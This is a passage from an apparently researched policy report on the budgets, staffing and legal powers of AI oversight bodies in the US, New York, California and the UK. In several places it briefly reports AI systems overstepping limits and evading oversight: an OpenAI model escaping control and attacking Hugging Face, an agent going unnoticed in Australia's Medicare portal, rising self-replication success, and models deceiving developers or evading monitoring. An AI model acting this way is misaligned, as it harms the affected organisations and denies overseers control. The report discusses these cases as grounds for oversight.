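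Chris Fall took over at the end of April. He had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then spent almost four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research. He resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director alongside his main job, and ABC News reports that other staff have left too.

These changes came at a bad time for the budget. In June, Gates and Szakal listed the Commerce Department's and White House's decisions on the fiscal 2028 request among the next steps, so CAISSI has lacked a permanent director for at least part of the period when officials settle that request. A vacancy also makes it harder to spend a budget increase well, since a new director may want to hire different people or run different tests.

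The White House has little money of its own to give CAISSI. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, has a budget of $8 million a year, according to a House Science Committee briefing (2026). CAISSI's officials now informally report to the White House, and some people hope these closer ties will bring the centre more money, but any substantial increase would have to come from Congress or from another agency's budget.

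### NIST's budget and buildings

NIST's total budget rose by 60% in fiscal 2026, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, but little of the increase was available to CAISI. Of the extra $690 million, $663 million went to local projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's own laboratory research fell by $13 million, according to budget slides by Gates and Szakal from March 2026.

The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut laboratory research by a further $115 million while raising CAISSI's budget by $17 million. The rest of NIST's laboratory work would therefore lose about $132 million, or 16%. NIST says it would protect work in several fields, including AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing, so the largest cuts would probably fall elsewhere. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress on 22 July 2026 that federal funding for scientific research as a whole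 would also decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

CAISI is part of NIST, which is shrinking, so it has some problems that its own budget doesn't show. It depends on NIST for buildings and administration, and probably also for advice from other laboratories on measurement and computer security. In 2024 a Washington Post investigation found that tight budgets had left NIST short of staff in key technology areas, and that many of its facilities in Maryland and Colorado fell below acceptable building standards.

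Congress raised NIST's facilities funding from $88 million to $128 million in fiscal 2026. Recurring costs take about $57 million of that, leaving $71 million for repairs and improvements such as replacing roofs and chillers. The White House and the House committee both propose cutting the total back to $88 million in fiscal 2027. NIST's plan for the White House request would leave $34 million for projects, including $5.5 million to modernise lifts, which is more than half of what CAISI receives from Congress in a year.

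The plan lists no secure computing facility for testing AI. The Federation of American Scientists' set-up estimate of $155–275 million includes one. Even the lower figure is well above the total NIST would have for buildings in fiscal 2027. If CAISSI is to test secret models on its own machines, Congress will have to fund the facility separately, or another agency will have to share one.

### Who wants a larger budget

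A bill to put CAISSI into law would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, double its current appropriation but $8 million less than the White House requested. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the bill. The House Science Committee approved it in June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

At the hearing with Kratsios on 22 July, Obernolte said the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't show that $100 million is the right amount. Obernolte had earlier proposed an amendment to raise his bill's figure to $100 million, to reflect the extra work Congress expected of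 the centre. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not name a sum. FedScoop reports that he wants talented people to join the centre for limited "tours of duty", and that he thinks this takes money because they could easily earn more in private companies. His support matters because he speaks for an administration that is cutting much of the science budget.

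The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a conservative case for more funding. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) argues that only the federal government can properly assess AI systems, including foreign ones, for abilities that matter to national security. He also sees the centre as a way to spot problems early. He writes that a small office following trends in computing could have predicted, years in advance, the energy shortage now holding back American AI, and the government could have started removing regulations sooner. He wants Congress to give the centre a legal basis as well as money, so that a future administration can't easily redirect it.

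In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to raise funding for NIST and CAISSI above the fiscal 2026 level. They didn't specify an amount. They argued that good tests and standards help American companies compete and give the public reason to trust AI. The signatories include AI safety advocacy groups as well as the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. The Institute for Progress also signed the letter, so it isn't independent support for the institute's own estimate.

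OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. An AI company benefits if a competent federal tester finds dangerous flaws before customers or criminals do, and it may prefer voluntary tests by one federal body to binding rules from many states. These interests don't make the request wrong, but OpenAI's support is poor evidence that the centre would be a demanding overseer.

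### The case against an increase

Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISSI would need. The cost estimates depend on tasks that Congress has not written into law and that could change with the next executive order. This uncertainty is a good reason not to jump to $100 million, but a weaker reason to stay at $10 million, since the Institute for Progress estimates that even a limited centre would cost $26 million.

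It is also unclear how quickly CAISI could spend more money well. Going from $10 million to $28 million would mean hiring about 40 people, on the institute's assumptions, and going to $84 million would mean about 160. Most federal salaries can't exceed $195,200, while Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000. A centre without a permanent director could fill its new posts with whoever is available and then be unable to replace them with better people. Steady increases over several years would reduce this risk. CAISI could also spend some of the money sooner on computing and outside contractors, although it would still need someone on staff who can judge the contractors' work.

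Other critics doubt that testing achieves enough. Rob van der Veer, who founded an open-source project on AI security, told Goldman that models "will remain fragile, no matter how much we test them". He still favours testing, but wants organisations to design their systems on the assumption that the model can fail. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security non-profit, counts 23 security risks inside large language models that only the models' developers manage. He wants outsiders to be able to examine the models' inner workings. If adopted, his proposal would give CAISI more work and require a larger budget.

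Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, has a more political concern, that the administration wants to own evaluations and use them as a tool. Taxpayers would get less from a larger CAISI if officials could choose which results to release, and the centre has already stopped publishing its reports. Her objection is a better argument for attaching conditions to new money, such as a duty to publish, than for withholding it.

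CAISSI's growth may leave less money for NIST's other laboratories, whose measurement work also serves industry and the public, but it explains little of their proposed cut. The White House's request would give the centre $17 million more, raising its share of NIST's laboratory budget from 1.3% to 3.8%, and cut the other laboratories by $132 million. If Congress gave them CAISSI's increase instead, it would reverse only about an eighth of that cut.

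## Can other US agencies and the states oversee AI with the staff they have?

CAISI can test models but cannot compel anyone. Other American agencies have legal powers, mostly under laws that long predate chatbots, but it is hard to tell how many of their staff understand AI. California and New York have gone further than Congress by passing laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. In September 2026, New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI office, just over three months before its law takes effect.

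### Federal agencies with older powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, so it can pursue an AI company for false claims about a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that uses AI to read scans. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, against attackers who may now use AI.

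These agencies' total budgets are a poor measure of their capacity to oversee AI, since the money also pays for much other work. A count of their AI specialists would be more useful, but even Congress lacks good data on them. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) says that agencies don't give Congress enough information about hiring problems, occupations and talent gaps, and that they have long struggled to work out which skills they need.

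The best official evidence is about whether agencies have planned how to regulate AI. In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued a memorandum on regulating uses of AI that required agencies with regulatory authority to review their powers over AI and send OMB a plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later checked whether they had done so. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 civilian departments and agencies and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. GAO recommended that the departments of Agriculture, Interior and Homeland Security, among others, finish the review and send in their plans.

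The Departments of Agriculture, Interior and Homeland Security all told GAO in 2024 that they expected to finish by the end of that year. But by July 2025, GAO counted only four of its 35 recommendations as implemented, and none were for those three departments. One was for the Department of Transportation, which includes the car-safety regulator and had submitted its plan. The other three were for OMB and the government's personnel office.

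The White House is partly to blame, because its Office of Science and Technology Policy had not told agencies whether the memorandum covered them. The office disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it do so. An agency that doesn't know whether it has a duty is unlikely to hire people to carry it out. For one of the four successes, GAO had asked OMB for a public timetable of its AI guidance and accepted President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as meeting the request. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

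| Agency | Where it meets AI | Evidence on its preparation |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | False claims and unfair practices | GAO's 2023 review did not cover it |
| FDA | Medical devices that use AI | GAO's recommendations to its parent department, Health and Human Services, concerned the department's own AI |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Exports of AI chips | GAO's recommendations to its parent department, Commerce, concerned the department's own AI |
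| CISA | Attacks on networks and infrastructure | Its parent department, Homeland Security, had not met GAO's recommendation on regulatory planning by July 2025 |

The entries for the FDA and the export-control bureau are mildly encouraging, since GAO did not ask their departments for a regulatory plan. But they don't show that either agency has enough staff, because a department can write a good plan without having the people to carry it out.

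### What the findings on agencies' own AI add

Most of GAO's 35 recommendations concern the government's own use of AI. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in fiscal 2022, and were running about 200 of them. Only five of the twenty gave complete information about every use. This is poor record-keeping, but it is little evidence of whether an FDA reviewer can judge a diagnostic tool. A later GAO report, from March 2026 and also on the government's own AI, found that OMB's guidance to agencies did not adequately address eight of ten privacy problems, according to Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

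Specialists who work on the government's own AI could also oversee companies' AI, so data on federal AI jobs is relevant to oversight. By May 2024 the personnel office had estimated how many federal jobs involve AI and forecast future numbers, but it had neither created nor updated an occupational category for them. The estimate covers all AI-related jobs, so it doesn't show how many people can examine a company's model.

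The Partnership for Public Service also reports that the Trump administration's workforce cuts shrank the government's already small technical staff. Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists at the Pentagon, resigned in April 2025. Their departure leaves fewer experts for other agencies to borrow, although they were not overseeing AI companies themselves. The Partnership trains government AI leaders and wants Congress to spend more on technical staff, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its complaint about missing data is still persuasive, because the Partnership is asking Congress to collect figures that might prove it wrong.

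The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, describes the federal cybersecurity agency CISA as "weakened to the point of offering no meaningful defense", but gives no staff or budget figures to support this.

The same group describes an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models for national security risks before release. The order allows 30 days for vetting, down from 90 in an earlier version. No agency can recruit a specialist in 30 days, so the shorter period makes it more important to have the right staff already.

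### New York's two teams

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

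Under the act, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) registers developers and receives reports, and the state attorney general takes offenders to court. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out DIGIT's tasks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened. Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. DIGIT must keep these summaries secure, review every incident report from a developer and publish an annual report from 2028. It can also write further rules.

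DIGIT may receive few incident reports because the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm also counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. An incident like the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably count only as this kind of deception, and the developer could dispute that.

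The quarterly summaries will probably be the larger task. If ten companies qualify as large developers, DIGIT will receive about 40 summaries a year. A handful of people can read that many, but only someone who knows how laboratories test their models can tell whether a reassuring summary is right. The act gives DIGIT no explicit power to run tests or inspect a laboratory. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators removed the bill's original requirement that large developers hire outside auditors. DIGIT will therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to put in their summaries.

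DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that has to write forms and rules, but it will also need engineers if it is to question what developers send. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register.

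The attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI unit on 17 November, 45 days before the act takes effect. She had chosen Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it and was still hiring the rest of the team, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also handle privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users, features that may harm children, and AI-generated intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Handling complaints from the public may well take up more of its time than overseeing frontier developers.

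The attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

### Who pays for New York's office

Large frontier developers will pay for DIGIT's work on the RAISE Act. The Department of Financial Services will charge each of them a proportionate share of "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid, and one that doesn't register can be fined $1,000 a day.

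The act sets no limit on the total and does not define the shares, so the department could base them on revenue, the number of models or something else. The amounts are likely to be small for the companies. If DIGIT employed 20 people at $351,000 each, the Institute for Progress's estimate for a federal specialist, the office would cost about $7 million a year. Ten developers paying equal shares would each owe about $700,000, or 0.14% of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large.

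This arrangement suits the New York State Department of Financial Services, which told legislators in 2025 that assessments on the companies it regulates already cover its whole budget. It oversees more than 3,000 financial institutions, so it has experience calculating and collecting these payments. CAISI, by contrast, depends on Congress for its funding each year.

The department has also shown that it can build a specialist team. Asrow (2026), its acting head, testified in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that its virtual-currency team had tripled in size under her leadership, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. The department also increased the staff of its insurance fraud bureau by 28% in six months. These are an official's claims about her own work, and a financial regulator can probably find experts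 in cryptocurrency or insurance fraud more easily than people who can evaluate a frontier model. Still, her testimony makes it plausible that DIGIT could grow quickly once it can charge developers.

The charge covers only the cost of administering the RAISE Act. Asrow described DIGIT as a central body for digital safety and technology governance in general, and money for that wider work has to come from somewhere else. The act also doesn't mention the attorney general's costs, so the new enforcement unit will probably depend on her office's ordinary budget. If so, New York's funding for acting on reports will be less secure than its funding for reading them.

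The federal government could end this arrangement. An order that President Trump signed in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws and authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI, according to StateScoop. If Congress passed the bill and it overrode the RAISE Act, DIGIT would presumably lose the money from the charge. That loss could be immediate, while CAISSI would receive the $100 million only if Congress separately appropriated it.

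### California and the other states

California passed a similar law in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Incident reports under the law go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
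| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Charge on developers | None | Proportionate shares of the cost |

MultiState notes that California's law has no equivalent of New York's charge, so the work there has to compete with the state's other spending. California's emergency office is a reasonable place to report a disaster, but it seems less suited to judging whether a model has learned to deceive its developer. The longer reporting deadline also gives the office less chance to act during an incident. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits, which would pass some of the technical work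 to people outside the state government.

New York and California could save effort by sharing the reports they receive. New York's act allows DIGIT to pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and exempts the reports it passes on from the state's freedom of information law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California could then learn of an incident days before its own reporting deadline, and states without a frontier AI law could learn of it without setting up an office. If none of the recipients could assess the reports, however, sharing them would not supply the missing expertise.

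Most states have little money or staff for AI. In a November 2026 survey of state technology chiefs, reported by StateScoop, 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. At least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI, but many of those officials lacked the staff, money and authority for the job. The survey concerns AI inside state governments, so it doesn't measure whether attorneys general can investigate developers. But it suggests that they will struggle to get technical help from their state's technology department.

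### Specialists in each agency or one body for models

If existing agencies lack only AI expertise, giving each some AI specialists would be simpler than creating a new regulator, since they already have investigators and lawyers and know their industries. New York's financial regulator, for example, issued guidance in 2024 on insurers' use of AI in underwriting and pricing, and on the cybersecurity risks of AI. Judging whether an insurer's algorithm sets unfair prices takes a great deal of knowledge about insurance, which a laboratory for testing frontier models would not have.

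Putting a team of five in each of the 23 agencies that GAO reviewed would take 115 people and cost about $40 million a year, based on the Institute for Progress's figures. That is more than the $28 million the White House requested for all of CAISSI in fiscal 2027. The teams would also compete with one another and with CAISSI for the same few specialists. Sharing specialists would cost less. The New York attorney general's new unit will do this within her office by lending technical expertise to investigations that other divisions run.

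A harder problem is that agencies regulate particular uses, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and can pose some dangers before it is put to any of them. For example, a developer might use a model only inside its own laboratory, where the model learns to evade monitoring. If the developer has sold nothing to consumers, put no medical device on the market and exported no chips, the FTC, the FDA and the export-control bureau would have no clear reason to investigate, even if each had an excellent AI team. CISA might become involved if the model attacked someone's network, but by then the damage would have started. The 2020 memorandum has the same limitation, because its questions to agencies concerned their authority over "applications" of AI.

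Adding specialists therefore works well for AI in medicine, insurance or cars, where an agency already has a clear duty and mainly lacks people who understand the technology. It does little about the most serious risks of frontier models unless a legislature also makes some agency responsible for the models themselves. New York did this when it gave a financial regulator a new law to administer and a way to pay for the work. DIGIT still has no independent way to check what developers tell it. It could use CAISSI's test results instead of running its own tests, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, and the RAISE Act cannot oblige a federal agency to share them.

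## Has the United Kingdom funded AI oversight adequately?

The UK's AISI has over a hundred technical experts and a budget planned until 2030 but no legal powers, whereas New York gave an office legal duties over frontier developers before that office had any full-time employees. In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI another £120 million, probably enough to expand its testing as well as keep it going. The UK regulators that do have legal powers over AI companies have received much less money for AI work.

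### AISI's budget since 2023

In 2023 the government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. AISI gives its current funding as £66 million per financial year. That was the planned budget for the year that ended in March 2026. In October 2025 AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published lower planned budgets for later years.

| Period | AISI's funding | Status |
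|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money for the taskforce |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned budget |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Planned budget, £240 million in all |
| Announced October 2026 | £120 million | Extra money, no period given |

The £240 million also appears in news stories as a single award. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it as AISI's share of the government's June 2025 spending settlement. It is the same money as the £60 million a year, so adding the two would count it twice.

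AISI's funding was due to fall from £66 million to £60 million, a cut of 9% before inflation. Of the nine organisations and programmes DSIT (2025) planned for, only AISI and the UK's contribution to EU research programmes were due to get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The department's research budget as a whole was due to grow faster than inflation. According to a footnote, AISI's money was meant to "maintain current operations", so the government had not planned for AISI to grow, although the models it tests were becoming more capable every few months.

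DSIT also treats the yearly figures as a guide. It can move money between years and take it from programmes that underspend or don't deliver what it expected. Even so, a four-year plan is far more useful to an employer than CAISI's one-year appropriations and stopgap laws. At £60 million, AISI's budget is about 7.8 times the $10 million a year that Congress provides for CAISI, down from 8.6 times at £66 million.

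### How much the extra £120 million adds

HM Treasury first announced the new money on 24 October 2026, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), as "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI. It did not say how many years the money would cover. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) and Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) don't either, although Stan gives a three-year period for a smaller item, the AI Economics Institute. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists the £120 million as part of the Budget that the Chancellor, John Healey, presented on 28 October. The Budget therefore confirmed the sum, but the period remains unclear.

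The period makes a large difference to what AISI can do with the money:

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |
| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Two years, 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million, then £60 million |

The first two rows seem most likely because they match the years for which AISI already has a planned budget. The two-year version would double AISI's budget and then halve it, which is a poor way to pay for permanent staff. The two-year version would make more sense if much of the money were for equipment or secure facilities, and AISI still has security work to do after its agents acted against real organisations in July.

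Some of the £120 million only makes up for the earlier cut. If prices rise by 2% a year, AISI would need about £277 million over the four years to keep its 2025/26 spending power, £37 million more than the £240 million it was due to receive. That leaves about £83 million of the £120 million for growth, or roughly £21 million a year if the money runs to March 2030.

The rest of the Budget's AI package is mostly for other purposes. Koopman puts the whole package at more than £700 million. It includes £165 million for biosecurity (with a new laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will give credits for their models), £130 million for two cyber defence projects, and money for British technology companies. This spending may protect the country from the effects of AI, but it doesn't fund checks on AI developers. A new National Agentic Security Unit will do some monitoring, with £40 million to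 detect AI agents operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. AISI and this unit together account for £160 million, less than a quarter of the package.

### Staff and computing

AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in June 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Both numbers are minimums and exclude policy, strategy and operations staff, so they can't show whether AISI grew over the summer.

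Dividing AISI's £60 million budget by 100 technical experts gives £600,000 each, which also has to cover support staff, computing, grants and security. The Institute for Progress's plan to equip CAISI comes to about $568,000 (£437,000) per specialist. British salaries are lower than American ones, so AISI must either employ well over 100 specialists or spend more than the plan does on other things, such as research grants. A published breakdown of the budget would show which.

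AISI has unusually good access to computing. It has priority on national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion in total. Universities and companies also use these facilities, and AISI does not publish its share. The 2025 spending settlement also funds a twentyfold expansion of one of them, the AI Research Resource.

Supercomputers are most useful for AISI's own research and for testing open-weight models, which it can run itself. AISI normally has to test closed models through the developer's systems, so access to a national supercomputer doesn't help much. Those tests can cost a lot. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which AISI cautioned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

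AISI's budget looks comfortable while its tests stay near their present length, but much longer tests could exceed it. Ten attempts at its simulated network attack cost about $5,600 at the list price of a leading American model. If AISI gave 15 models a year ten tests of that length, with ten attempts at each, it would pay roughly £650,000 at list prices, or 1% of its £60 million budget. Using ten times as many tokens per attempt would raise the cost to £6.5 million, which AISI could still afford. Using a hundred times as many would raise it to £65 million, more than the whole budget. Falling prices would offset some of this increase, and developers may give testers free access.

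### What the money has produced

AISI's best-known publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It covers more than 30 models and two years of evaluations, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on tests of self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

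The institute also found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. This is a weak measure of value for money, since a smaller team might have found some flaw in each system too. For certain kinds of harmful request, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. Developers deserve credit for that improvement, but it makes AISI's work more expensive. If a tester once needed three hours to get past a safeguard, the same job would now take 120 hours, or three working weeks. Safeguards vary a good deal between models, so the increase won't apply everywhere.

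*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, relying on the government's own account. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Narayan said AISI's testing had found "a large number" of them. Neither claim is much use without information on how serious the flaws were, whether the developers fixed them and how many others AISI missed. The vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their safety documents are better evidence, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its product.

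Outsiders can check some of AISI's work much more easily than the rest:

| Output | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Inspect, AISI's testing software | Nearly everything, because the code is public |
| Published tests of named models | The results, and the methods where other testers can repeat them |
| Vulnerabilities in developers' documents | That the developer accepts the finding |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Broad trends, but the aggregated results are hard to trace to one model |
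| Unpublished tests before release | Very little |
| Over £15 million in research grants | Whatever research the recipients publish |

Inspect may be the best bargain on this list. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States, so AISI's spending on it saves money for testers elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard tool, but only with continued government support.

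Testing models before release is probably AISI's most valuable work, and also the least visible to the public. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. But Parliament could ask for a yearly count of models tested, serious flaws found and flaws fixed, without technical details. The UK government describes the *Trends Report* as "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI, but the report makes only the trends visible, not what AISI achieves with each developer.

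### What AISI cannot do

AISI has no legal powers, so it can't delay a release, and it can see a model early only if the developer is willing. In September 2026 that willingness turned out to depend partly on the US government.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had by then declined twice in a month to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House reversed its position after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, describes the original measure as a request to developers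 such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, writes that the administration had blocked access for any testing body outside the United States. AISI had no legal remedy in either case.

AISI costs £60 million a year, or about £2.8 million for every 17 days. It did not waste that money, because its staff could still test models already on sale, and they published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But AISI lost the chance to find flaws in new models while developers could still fix them before release, and another £120 million would not have restored its pre-release access.

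By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published that day, says this followed work with the developers and the US government. In it, Narayan told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Narayan could not make this an order because the minister had no power to stop a release.

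AISI does have influence. Transformer reports that AISI contributes to regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend the country against cyberattacks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI can use these connections to warn the right minister quickly. They are less useful if the minister has no law to apply, and they could disappear with a change of government or staff.

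### The state of legislation

Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but the government's plans so far are modest. They concern the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers want to examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and the risk that autonomous systems evade human control.

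Muncaster reports that the bill will be amended. The Cabinet Office is more cautious, writing that the government will "explore strengthening" parts of it and work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of these services. The Cabinet Office's wording is the safer guide, because exploring a change commits the government to very little.

None of the changes it describes would require developers to give AISI their models before release. Even if Parliament passed them all, AISI's tests would still depend on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted on 17 November that only legislation could change this.

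Incident reporting would still help, since a public body could learn of failures that companies now keep to themselves. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the results would depend on which organisations the rules cover and how they define an incident. She also argued that companies can only report what they notice, citing an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that took months to come to light. Her company sells products that detect such things, but her point is sound. The public body would also need analysts to read the reports. Without them, the UK would have much the same problem as New York's DIGIT.

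### Whether AISI has enough for its tasks

Nobody has published a task-by-task estimate for AISI like the Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI. The closest equivalent is DSIT's judgement in 2025 that £60 million a year would maintain AISI's current operations. AISI has no obvious funding gap if its task is to keep testing models as it did in 2025, and the extra £120 million can go towards longer tests and stronger safeguards.

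But the government has been adding tasks. The Treasury expects AISI to develop technical standards with the new money. Narayan wants the institute to play a large part in international work on standards, and the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. AISI is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the Cabinet Office says will require new expertise. The government also hopes to support AI verification, which involves checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

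Each of these jobs needs the same kind of person who runs AISI's tests, and AISI competes for them with companies that pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They would rather AISI did not become a research funder or lead the public sector's adoption of AI. But their own proposals would also keep it busy, because they want it to help build a British industry of private testers, set requirements for companies that check models used in critical infrastructure, and lead research on verification and on tracing what AI agents do. They suggest that AISI could free some staff by doing less testing before release.

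Other organisations can write standards or support private testing companies, but very few can examine an unreleased frontier model with the developer's help, so AISI would lose a rare ability if it gave up this work to take on those tasks. Its uncertain access to the models is a better reason to seek a legal right to it than to stop testing them. If the government wants the other tasks done as well, the extra money will be enough only if AISI can hire more specialists. AISI can't know how many permanent posts it can afford until the Treasury says what period the £120 million covers.

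### The regulators with legal powers

The UK leaves most AI enforcement to its existing sector regulators. The data protection regulator can investigate how companies use personal information to train models. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety law, which covers some AI services. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates diagnostic software, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees banks and insurers that use AI to make decisions about customers.

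The government announced £10 million in February 2024 to improve regulators' AI skills and tools. That is two months of AISI's current budget. If ten regulators had shared it equally, each would have had £1 million, enough to employ five specialists for two years at £100,000 a year each. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sum clearly insufficient, especially compared with the revenues of leading AI developers, and called for more funding.

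The October 2026 package did little to change this. Reuters' itemised list includes money for chip design, regional mayors and a prize for AI in public services, but nothing for these regulators. The Treasury does plan to examine a regulatory sandbox, where companies could test, under a regulator's supervision, AI agents that defend computer networks, but its purpose is to help companies deploy the agents.

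Regulators also spend money on AI beyond what they receive in special grants. Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority charge fees to the companies they regulate, so they can pay for AI specialists without waiting for the Treasury. The £10 million is therefore an underestimate of their capacity, though it is hard to tell by how much. Regulators that depend more on government grants have less freedom to hire specialists this way.

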